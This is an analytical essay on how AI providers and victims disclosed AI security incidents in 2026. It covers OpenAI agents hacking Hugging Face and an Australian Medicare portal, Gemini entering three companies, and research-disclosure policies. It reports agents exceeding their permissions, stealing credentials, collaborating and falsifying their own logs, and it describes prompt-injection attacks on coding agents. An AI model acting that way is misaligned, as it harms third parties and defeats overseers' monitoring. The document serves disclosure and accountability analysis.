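Notices about a provider's own failures can contain some advertising as well. In its first notice about Hugging Face, OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented", said that it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and invited other defenders to apply for special access to its models. OpenAI also admitted that it had lost control of those models, and readers needed to know how capable they were. But it said much more about the models' skill than about the staff who might have stopped them.

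### How providers disclosed the break-ins of 2026

In 2026, four of the Forum's members had to explain why their models had entered other people's systems. Several of the cases came from tests run by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it notified all the relevant developers in late July. A dash in the table marks a missing date.

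| Provider and incident | Event | Provider detected it or heard of it | Victim told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 20 July | First notice 21 July, talk 5 August, full report 26 August |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July, according to Irregular | – | 18 September |
| Anthropic: four incidents during security tests | – | Late July for those in Irregular's tests, according to Irregular | – | 30 July to 9 September |
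| Anthropic: 20 visa applications | May and August | – | – | October |
| Meta: another company's systems | – | Late July, according to Irregular | – | August |

OpenAI looks the quickest to disclose in the table. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later. But Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, so OpenAI could have kept only its own part secret.

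The discovery was partly luck. After the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (OpenAI's August report dates this inquiry to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts it on 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.) Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that their agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Each company had been investigating a different part of the same incident. This is the strongest practical argument for private contact between a provider and a possible victim, even when neither is yet sure there is anything to disclose.

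How quickly OpenAI disclosed the incident also depends on the starting date used. The first notice credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the unusual activity. The Black Hat talk, two weeks later, traced the trouble back to May, when agents had first reached the internet without permission. The August report added what staff had known at the time. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and going online against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI removed that access and repaired what it had found, then resumed its hacking tests two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

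OpenAI informed the public two days after the alert of 19 July, but eight weeks after the first sighting in May. The early signs did not involve the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood what the agents' messages meant. The first notice may have left out the warnings because the company had not yet connected them. Whatever the reason, other companies that run agents had to wait five weeks for the most useful lesson, that staff had seen the problem and let the test continue.

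OpenAI and the press described the August findings differently. OpenAI wrote that "some early signals" could, with hindsight, have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also calculated that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is reassuring, but outsiders would need the original records to check it. OpenAI hired the research groups METR and Redwood Research as outside reviewers, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period begins after both early alerts and ends before the company's response.

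Even so, OpenAI published far more than it had to. It dated its updates, gave a timeline that was accurate to the minute in places, and included decisions that embarrass it. The report also covers earlier episodes in May, when agents doing unrelated work used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials, which a company concerned only with its legal position would have left out.

Google's record is harder to defend. In May, its Gemini model entered three companies' systems during an exercise in which it was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, and The Wall Street Journal was the first to report them. Google says it contacted the companies, but Sabin does not say when. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google in its headline of keeping the matter quiet "for months".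 If Irregular's account is right, Google had known for just under two months, and the earlier delay was due to a failure to notice the incidents.

Other developers had already disclosed break-ins caused by the same faults in Irregular's tests, and Irregular says it had corrected the known faults weeks before Google's confirmation. Google could therefore argue that publication would have taught the public little. But the corrections also removed the usual reason for secrecy, which is to keep attackers from exploiting an unfixed flaw. The public still didn't know how many companies were affected or that Google's models had the same problem. This information would have helped people judge whether one developer had been careless or the whole industry was testing its models unsafely.

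Anthropic disclosed its four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. If it learned of the first ones from Irregular, it published them within days. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that a configuration error had connected its models to the internet while their instructions described a simulation. It could have blamed only the test, but it also judged that the models had behaved badly, because they dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. Only Anthropic could have made that assessment, because no one else had the models' full records. It took longer to disclose the visa applications, which it did in October, about five months after the first reached the State Department.

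Meta confirmed its case in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google confirmed its own at least two weeks later, although Irregular says it informed the relevant developers at about the same time.

Comparisons like these depend heavily on dates supplied by the providers and their tester. A company that counts from when its leaders understood an incident will look faster than one that counts from the first alert, even if both reacted in the same way. Victims can sometimes supply an independent date, as Hugging Face did, but the three companies that Gemini entered have not published their own timelines.

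### What a provider would tell each audience

A model provider's own staff need the most information, and they need it quickly. OpenAI's new rules are a reasonable model. Its monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts go to someone on duty at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff could identify the test behind the alert and still let it run. OpenAI also plans to decide in advance who may halt a test and who coordinates notices to victims. Employees also need a way to report what the monitors miss, and Anthropic gives its staff an emergency alert system and a forum for general concerns.

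A provider should tell its rivals about a method of attack, or a fault in a shared supplier's tests, as soon as it has good evidence of it. The rivals do not need customers' names or details of how the provider trains its models. For example, a provider that finds its agents on the open internet during a test by Irregular could warn other providers the same day, and they could check their own tests before anyone knew the full cause.

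Customers mainly want to know whether the incident affects them. The provider would tell them which model versions and dates were involved, whether anyone accessed their data and what they should change. It would also give their security teams indicators to search for, but leave out other customers' names. If an agent has entered the systems of an organization that isn't a customer, that organization should get the same information, plus the agent's records of what it did there.

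An authority would receive whatever the law requires, any evidence that might identify an attacker, and a timeline that starts with the first alert. Providers have begun to prepare for this. Anthropic says in its *Voluntary Commitments* that its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers its response to safety incidents and serves as its compliance plan for SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. A provider would be sensible to tell the authority which findings are still provisional, so that a later correction does not look like an attempt to mislead.

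Providers can withhold technical details until others have repaired the flaw, but they should disclose that an incident happened without waiting for those repairs. A one-page first notice could cover what the model did, who has been affected, what the provider has stopped and what it does not yet know. Later versions would add dated corrections and the date when anyone at the company first saw a warning sign. Providers have the most reason to leave out that date, though OpenAI included it in its August report.

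## Users and affected outsiders: the need to know in time

People harmed by an AI security incident usually cannot detect it themselves. For example, if a retailer's AI assistant leaks a shopper's order record, a fraudster can phone the shopper and pass as the retailer by describing what was in their last parcel. The retailer has the logs and its provider runs the model, but the shopper knows only about the call. Until one of the companies tells the shopper about the leak, the fraud can keep working.

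### What a notice lets people do

People seldom find out on their own that their data has been exposed. Mayer, Zou and colleagues recruited 413 people for *"Now I'm a bit angry"* (2021), looked up data breaches that had exposed their email addresses, and asked those affected about up to three breaches each. The participants had not heard of 74% of these breaches. When an AI assistant sends out records through its normal email account, there may be even fewer outward signs than in an ordinary breach, since nobody loses access to anything and no ransom note appears.

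An individual can act on very little information. The shopper needs to know what leaked, roughly when, and what to do today, such as change a password or distrust any caller who quotes an order number. The text of the malicious email would not help. To seek compensation, the shopper also needs a dated statement of what the retailer lost. A dozen companies may hold the same address and phone number, so without that statement it would be hard to show a bank or a court where the fraudster got the details.

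A business customer needs more information than an individual because it can do much more with it. It can search its own logs, cancel the keys it gave to the AI system, switch the system off or change supplier. It also needs the information sooner, because it can't warn its own customers until it knows. If each company in a chain of three takes two weeks to investigate before warning the next, the individual at the end waits six weeks. To decide whether to change supplier, the business has to know whether the supplier's staff saw and ignored warning signs, which is what a supplier is least willing to disclose.

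An outsider with no contract is in a worse position than a customer. It has no account manager to call and no agreed deadline for notice, and it may never have heard of the company whose agent entered its systems. When a notice arrives, the outsider first has to check that it is genuine. Then it needs to know whether the intrusion is over, what the agent read, changed or left behind, and who at the company can answer questions. It can't punish the company for a late notice by taking its business elsewhere, so it has to rely on publicity, the police or the courts.

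### Why they might want less disclosure

Users' data can end up in a report. The logs of a hijacked assistant contain whatever people typed into it, and people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and disputes with their employers. Removing names may not protect someone whose account of a lawsuit identifies them. A user can reasonably want investigators to read the conversation but object to having it included in an incident database, even a confidential one.

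Frequent warnings also lose their effect. Most participants in the study by Mayer and colleagues believed that the breaches would not affect them, even after seeing the details. The wording of notices makes this worse. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) analysed 161 breach notifications and found them long and hard to read. Many companies played down the chance that the reader was affected, and few explained which steps were urgent. Fraudsters can also imitate notices, and the people holding the retailer's order records could use them to write a convincing one. Individuals are better off with a few notices that each give them something specific to do than with one for every flaw.

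A business customer may fear publicity as much as its supplier does. Suppose a law firm uses an AI service to search its case files and the service leaks some of them. The firm wants every detail from the supplier within hours, but it doesn't want the supplier to publish a list of affected customers before it has spoken to its clients. Some of those clients will ask why it put their files into the service. The firm is both a victim of the leak and, to its clients, the deployer of the service that leaked their files.

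### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). When the model had trouble finding the figures, it entered a government system that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

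The government later had to release its own correspondence. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events:

- **19 June.** Between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by an agency called Services Australia. (Most other accounts give 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.)
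- **12 August.** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in internally. It had found it during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **10 September.** At 2.42 a.m. OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public. It described how the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, and offered a briefing and evidence. Nobody at the agency noticed the email that day.
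- **11 September.** At 2.12 p.m., almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's security staff found it in their "daily sweep" of the inbox.
- **14 September.** After the weekend, the staff began checking whether the flaw was real. The agency's head of information security gave other executives "an initial heads-up", and work on securing the portal was under way.
- **15 September.** The staff confirmed the vulnerability.
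- **About 19 September.** Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

The remaining dates come from press reports. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that collects other outlets' reporting, cites The Guardian as reporting that Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing the same day. Until then, Gallagher said, the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had done, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and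 that how it gave notice was also unacceptable.

The public therefore heard about the break-in 14 weeks after it happened. Nobody noticed it for up to eight of those weeks. OpenAI then knew for about four weeks before it told the agency, and the government knew for two weeks before it told the public. Albanese's complaint was fair, but the government's own delay was not trivial, and several days of it passed before anyone had opened the email or checked the flaw.

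OpenAI's choice of address made the delay longer. It reported the incident to an inbox for public tips, which is a normal place to report a vulnerability, and described the subject of its email as a "security vulnerability", although its own model had already exploited the flaw. The staff handled the email like any other public tip and spent their first working day checking whether the flaw existed. A phone call to the agency's head of security, or to the national cyber agency, would probably have reached the right people on the same day. Bot Mutiny also relays a report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Altman did not mention the break-in.

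### OpenAI's apology and its reasons

On 28 September OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again in person at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

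OpenAI's wait did not produce an accurate notice, although getting the facts right is the most respectable reason for waiting. In its email of 10 September, four weeks after recording the incident, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. In its statement of 28 September, it said that the model had retrieved credentials. OpenAI may have corrected the point privately in between, perhaps at the briefing. Even so, an agency that trusted the email had no reason to change those credentials at once, which is among the first things a victim should do after a break-in. A two-line warning in August that listed the credentials as "not yet checked" would have been more useful to Services Australia.

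OpenAI had identified activity at four agencies by mid-August but did not tell any of them until September. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales on 18 September, and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. OpenAI said the activity at the Institute fell below its thresholds for disclosure because the material its agents downloaded seemed to be public. But the agents had also tried and failed to get past the Institute's access controls. An organisation would want to know about such an attempt, because it can learn about its defences from a failed attack and the next one might succeed. OpenAI set the thresholds alone and did not say in its post what they were.

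The agencies also depended on OpenAI to learn what had happened inside their own systems. The Record, a cybersecurity news site whose analysis Bot Mutiny summarises, studied archived copies of the portal. It found that an upgrade in March 2025 had allowed guest access and that the site's own code sent queries to an address that needed no login. The agent may therefore have partly used a route that the site offered to everyone. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in the same article that he could not yet tell whether the event counted as a hack. OpenAI later disclosed that the model had run commands and taken credentials, which makes an innocent explanation less likely. As of early October, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. An affected outsider needs those logs because, without them, it learns about the intrusion largely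 from the company that owns the agent.

### The victim's wish to control the timing

The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready. An early announcement could have drawn other attackers to a portal that the agency had not yet secured, and ministers would have faced questions that nobody could answer before the briefing. Staff also had less noble reasons to worry, because the country's security agencies had failed to detect the break-in and the warning had sat in an inbox for a day and a half.

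Much the same mixture of motives leads providers to wait. In September the government wanted OpenAI to tell it everything immediately and to tell the public nothing yet. A victim can defend both wishes as long as the public silence has a time limit. The two weeks of silence probably did little harm to individual Australians, because the portal held aggregate statistics and the government said that the agent had accessed no personal information. If the agent had taken patients' records, the same two weeks would have left those patients exposed while officials prepared an announcement.

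A fair arrangement would notify the victim first, within a day or two of discovery, and allow it a short agreed period to secure its systems before either side could publish. Individuals whose own data had leaked would be told as soon as the victim identified them, regardless of when the incident was announced. OpenAI's promised taskforce of Australian experts is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year. The government already plans to make AI companies report hacks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*.

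### Whether disclosure costs a company its users' trust

*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016), a survey of American adults, suggests that most users stay with a company after learning of a breach, though companies often assume they will leave. Only 11% of those who had received a breach notice stopped dealing with the company, and 77% were highly satisfied with how it had responded. Some of the others may have stayed because leaving a bank or a hospital is hard, so staying doesn't necessarily show trust. The survey also found that 44% of people who received a notice already knew about the breach from another source, so the company could not have hidden it from them by staying silent.

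Who reveals a crisis first also seems to matter. In an experiment by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, *Stealing thunder* (2005), people who read about a crisis at an organisation found the organisation more credible when it revealed the crisis itself than when someone else did. Ratings of a fictional case are weaker evidence than the choices of real customers, and neither study concerned AI. But the finding fits the Australian case, in which OpenAI told the agency privately, let the prime minister tell the public, and published its own account four days later as an apology.

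### Repairs that customers never hear about

A company can avoid the question of trust by fixing a flaw and saying nothing. This is easy with AI services that run on the supplier's computers, because customers do not have to install the fix.

Zack Korman, an executive at the security company Pistachio, described such a case in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025). Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's documents, and an audit log is supposed to record each file it opens for an employee. Korman found that if an employee asked Copilot to summarise a file without including a link to it in the summary, the log did not show that Copilot had opened the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential plans this way without the log showing it. Korman found the problem by accident, so other people had probably triggered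 it unintentionally too. He reported it in July 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in August, but Microsoft told him it would not enter the flaw in the CVE catalogue and had no plans to inform customers.

Microsoft reasoned that customers had nothing to do because the repair would reach them automatically. Avoiding too many warnings is a good reason not to announce many small flaws, but it doesn't justify silence here, because the repair did not restore the missing log entries. A hospital that later used its log to show that nobody had opened a patient's file might have been relying on an incomplete record, and only Microsoft could have warned it. Whether customers still rely on anything the flaw has damaged is a better test of whether to warn them than whether they must install something.

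Silence about a vulnerability is riskier when customers control which version of the software they run. In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan described how attackers could hide instructions in comments and titles on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. AI coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub followed the instructions and leaked secret keys. The Register reported that all three companies had paid Guan rewards for the finding but published no security advisories. Guan pointed out that some users had set their systems to keep using a vulnerable version. Without an advisory, they might never learn that they needed to change it.

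Amazon did publish a notice in a similar case. In July 2025 someone slipped an instruction to delete users' files into its coding assistant, Amazon Q, and Amazon distributed the altered version. The company withdrew it and issued a clean one, but published its security bulletin only on 23 July, the day the news site 404 Media reported the story. Amazon said that a formatting error had kept the instruction from working. Otherwise, users who had installed that version and not heard about the problem could have lost files.

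### Reports that users and outsiders file themselves

Sometimes the victim is the only person who knows about an incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that a developer often cannot observe incidents involving its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that reporting should therefore cover the whole supply chain, and that it should take less effort.

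People who want to report something have several places to go, none of them designed mainly for this purpose.

| Where to report | Who can use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's support desk | Its customers | Staff may treat the incident as ordinary fraud or a wrong answer |
| The provider's report button or security address | Mostly people who use its products | An outsider may not know which company's model was involved |
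| The AI Incident Database | Anyone | A submission normally starts from a published account |
| A regulator under the EU's AI Act | Anyone who believes someone has broken the Act | The person must allege a breach of the law and not merely describe an event |
| The police | Victims of a suspected crime | Officers may not know how to preserve evidence from an AI system |

Under the AI Act, a company that builds on another company's general-purpose model can also complain about the provider to the EU's AI Office. Such a company has the technical staff to write a detailed complaint, but it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it can't easily replace.

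The shopper can supply only the time of the call and what the caller knew. A single report is almost no evidence of a leak at the retailer, since fraudsters get data from many places. But if forty shoppers reported callers who quoted orders from the same week, the retailer would know that it had a leak and roughly when it began. It could notice the pattern only if its support desk recorded these reports in one place and passed them to the security team. The retailer could also encourage more reports by giving each shopper a case number and, later, a sentence explaining what it found.

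## Researchers: publication, payment and legal risk

Forty shoppers with similar stories can show that a retailer's AI assistant is leaking order records, but not how the leak happens. A researcher who has studied commands hidden in emails may be able to explain it within a day and identify other assistants with the same weakness. Researchers usually want to publish such explanations. Publishing can bring them reputation, fees and customers, so readers have to take their interests into account, as they would a company's.

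### The case for publishing

A single successful attack proves little, because a language model can answer the same input differently each time. Other researchers need the exact inputs, the model version and the number of failed attempts to tell a real weakness from a fluke. A deployer needs the same details to check whether a fix works.

Publication also puts pressure on makers to fix flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recall that Boucher and colleagues reported that an invisible change to a text could mislead several companies' language software. They got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. A company can put off a fix indefinitely if no customer knows about the flaw. Once a researcher has set a publication date, the company has to fix the flaw or explain why it hasn't.

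Researchers also want companies to publish incident reports so that they can study the attacks that matter in practice. Piao and colleagues compared academic papers on AI security with 320 entries from the AI Incident Database. The papers mostly studied technical attacks, while most of the incidents involved harmful or false content. Some of that mismatch probably arises because the database relies on published accounts, but researchers cannot tell how much while companies keep less visible attacks private.

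### Credit, money and access

Academic careers depend on being first. A researcher who gives a company three months to repair a flaw may see another team publish it first, which is a reason to publish too soon. The same concern can delay a warning if the researcher tells nobody until a conference has accepted the paper. A paper that announces an attack on every leading model will also attract more readers than one that reports occasional success against two of them.

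Bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, usually rise with the severity of the flaw, so finders have a financial reason to describe the worst case. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same rates for these as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. A company can also buy a finder's silence by making confidentiality a condition of payment. Aonan Guan was paid for the flaws he found in AI coding agents but was still free to tell the agents' users about them.

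Researchers who study unreleased models depend on the companies for access. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It began with a note that METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Readers cannot tell whether this review changed anything. An evaluator that wants access to the next model also has a reason to soften its criticism before submitting a draft for review.

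A frightening report is good advertising for a security firm's products. Because they expect sales, firms also fund investigations that no university would. A firm is most likely to exaggerate when it describes a danger that its own product is supposed to prevent. If the incident happened to one of its customers, the firm may say nothing, because the customer's contract forbids disclosure or because the firm's own defences failed.

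### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between publishing a flaw at once and never publishing it. It usually goes roughly as follows:

1. The researcher confirms the flaw, looking at no more private data than the test requires, and records how to reproduce it.
2. The researcher sends the maker a private report.
3. The maker reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and says whether it will repair it.
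4. The two agree on a date for publication.
5. The maker repairs the flaw and the researcher tests the repair. One of them warns other makers whose systems may have the same flaw.
6. The researcher publishes. If the maker has ignored the report, the researcher publishes when the time runs out.

The maker has a reason to hurry because it knows the researcher will publish anyway. A non-disclosure agreement can remove that pressure by giving the maker a veto over publication. In return, the researcher may see records that no outsider could otherwise obtain.

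A bounty programme's scope determines which reports the maker will examine and pay for. A researcher whose finding falls outside that scope has less reason to wait for a fix before publishing, since the maker may never attempt one.

A provider's terms of service can stop security research before it starts. Cohen and Sherrets point out in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that these terms often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Testing a model properly can take thousands of automated queries, so the research itself may breach the terms, and the provider could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. A doctoral student without a lawyer may sensibly choose another subject, leaving the flaw unfixed until someone less scrupulous finds it.

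### What AI vendors invite researchers to report

Piao and colleagues took 264 AI vendors from the research firm Gartner's lists and searched for their disclosure policies on company websites, bounty platforms and search engines. They found 168 policies, of which 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and examined those 48 closely, including how they had changed since 2018. They also sorted all the vendors into three groups.

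| Profile | Share of vendors | Approach to AI flaws | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 17% (46) | Explain which AI flaws researchers may report and how | Model providers |
| Silent | 44% (115) | Accept security reports but do not mention AI | Makers of generative AI applications |
| Restrictive | 39% (103) | Reject reports about AI or have no reporting channel | Data science companies |

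Of the 264 vendors, 103 were labelled "restrictive", but 96 of these had no public channel for reports of any kind, so at most seven had a policy that turned AI reports away. The label therefore makes the group sound more hostile than it is. Some of the 96 may never have thought about the matter, but a researcher still has nowhere to send them a finding and no promise of protection.

Policies that mention AI also exclude many flaws. Ten of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, but only 3 of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaking and only 1 of 7 accepted reports of hallucinations, the false statements that models invent. Google said it was excluding jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That is a fair reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but a poor reason to refuse reports of them. Some vendors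 accept reports that earn no reward through a separate channel.

Legal protection also varied between policies. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish someone who tests a system or reports a flaw in good faith. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included one, compared with 18% of those that did not mention AI.

Piao and colleagues studied what vendors promise, not how they treat the people who report flaws to them. Their data end in August 2025, and policies were changing quickly. They left out companies that only put an AI chatbot on their websites, so a business like the retailer would not appear. Anyone who found the flaw in its assistant might have to report it through customer service and explain what prompt injection is.

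### The proposal for a common system

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a common system for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI. As Cohen and Sherrets summarise it, researchers would use a standard report form and follow clear rules on testing, and companies would offer them a safe harbour. A central hub would collect the reports and pass them to every company affected. Cohen and Sherrets work for HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for AI companies and helped write the paper, so their employer would benefit if more companies paid for reports. HackerOne has also lobbied for changes that would not earn it money directly. It supports an exemption from US copyright restrictions for good-faith AI research and has asked the Department of Justice to extend its protections for security researchers to people who test AI.

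Companies have adopted parts of this. Piao and colleagues counted more than fifteen that updated their rules on AI flaws in the first eight months of 2025, including seven that covered such flaws for the first time. Companies were already moving in this direction before the paper appeared, and at least twenty made updates in 2024. ETSI's 2026 framework is a small step towards the hub, since it helps people find incident records but does not collect them in one place.

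Evaluators have also set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy and follow it. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, wrote its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to meet that standard. The first version took effect in August 2026.

### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce treats a problem as a security vulnerability if almost everyone would agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific fix is feasible. Ordinary security holes usually qualify, as do a small number of severe jailbreaks, such as those that work against nearly all of a model's safeguards. Transluce normally tells the maker about a vulnerability before publishing it. If the system is public, Transluce publishes within 60 days of telling the maker, unless the two agree on a longer period and the maker is making an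 honest effort to fix the problem.

Most of what Transluce studies falls into its other category, behavioural flaws, such as a model flattering its users, manipulating them or responding badly to someone in a mental health crisis. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the maker before publishing, and whether to publish at all. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the maker is likely to complete it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy in the meantime would protect people.

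The distinction makes sense because waiting has different effects in the two cases. If attackers could use a flaw to steal data, delaying publication for sixty days gives the maker time to stop them. If a chatbot encourages vulnerable people to harm themselves, an attacker gains little from the news, but parents could act on it the same day. But Transluce makes this judgement alone, so a maker might learn from the newspapers about a flaw that it could have repaired in a week.

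The policy also has exceptions. Transluce may give no warning to a company that offers researchers no safe harbour or has retaliated against them, which gives companies a reason to offer safe harbour. It may withhold dangerous details, personal information and some of its test prompts. If it published every prompt, a maker could block those exact words and appear to have solved the problem. Transluce may also sign agreements that prevent it from following its own policy, though it promises to follow the policy's spirit as far as they allow. Researchers who gain more access through such agreements may therefore be less free to publish.

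### METR's investigation inside OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to study how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face in July. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked with them on contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their findings and the terms on which OpenAI gave them access.

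The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They had only about 285 of the records during the first two visits. OpenAI supplied most of the rest after they noted in a draft that their data were incomplete, which suggests that investigators have some power to obtain missing data if they can tell the public about it.

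The researchers also could not question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own staff too, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's own summary of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The researchers warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. A model from another company would have been a safer choice for at least some of the checking.

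OpenAI decided what the investigation covered. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The researchers agreed to answer seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. Nobody asked the researchers to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. The questions therefore did not cover the decision by OpenAI's staff to let the test continue after the monitoring alert of 27 June, even though the alert fell within the agreed dates.

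OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and where they could, they agreed with OpenAI on wording to mark the removals. They state at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. One exception was that OpenAI let them quote only thirty passages of the models' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They took no fee from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its models.

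In a footnote, the three researchers admit they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Researchers rarely disclose that the hope of future access has influenced their work, and the admission makes the rest of the report easier to trust.

Critics thought the terms were much too narrow. US congressman Greg Casar, who had asked OpenAI to release the agents' logs, wrote in a letter to the company that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute (Casar, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asked why OpenAI had excluded the agents' earlier escapes and why it had failed to preserve about 10% of the logs.

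These complaints are fair. OpenAI chose the questions and could edit the answers, so calling the investigation "independent" is an overstatement. But the researchers did not write a flattering report. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had falsified parts of their own records. Their work is good evidence on the seven questions, but it provides almost no evidence on whether OpenAI's staff acted responsibly. The main source on that is still OpenAI's own report, which drew on their findings.

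### What an outsider found later

Three weeks after both reports appeared, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and tested the site's defences as early as May. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher who was not on METR's team, had found that the agents took over two users' accounts on 13 May, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026).

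OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the events of 13 May and that it had told Hugging Face privately about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found. But the report had described the theft of one user's credentials, and the researchers said the agents had done more. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found a link to the July attack, and the researchers saw no evidence that the agents had broken into Hugging Face's own network in May.

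Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed this behaviour in May. That is possible but far from certain, since OpenAI's staff let the test continue even after the alert in June.

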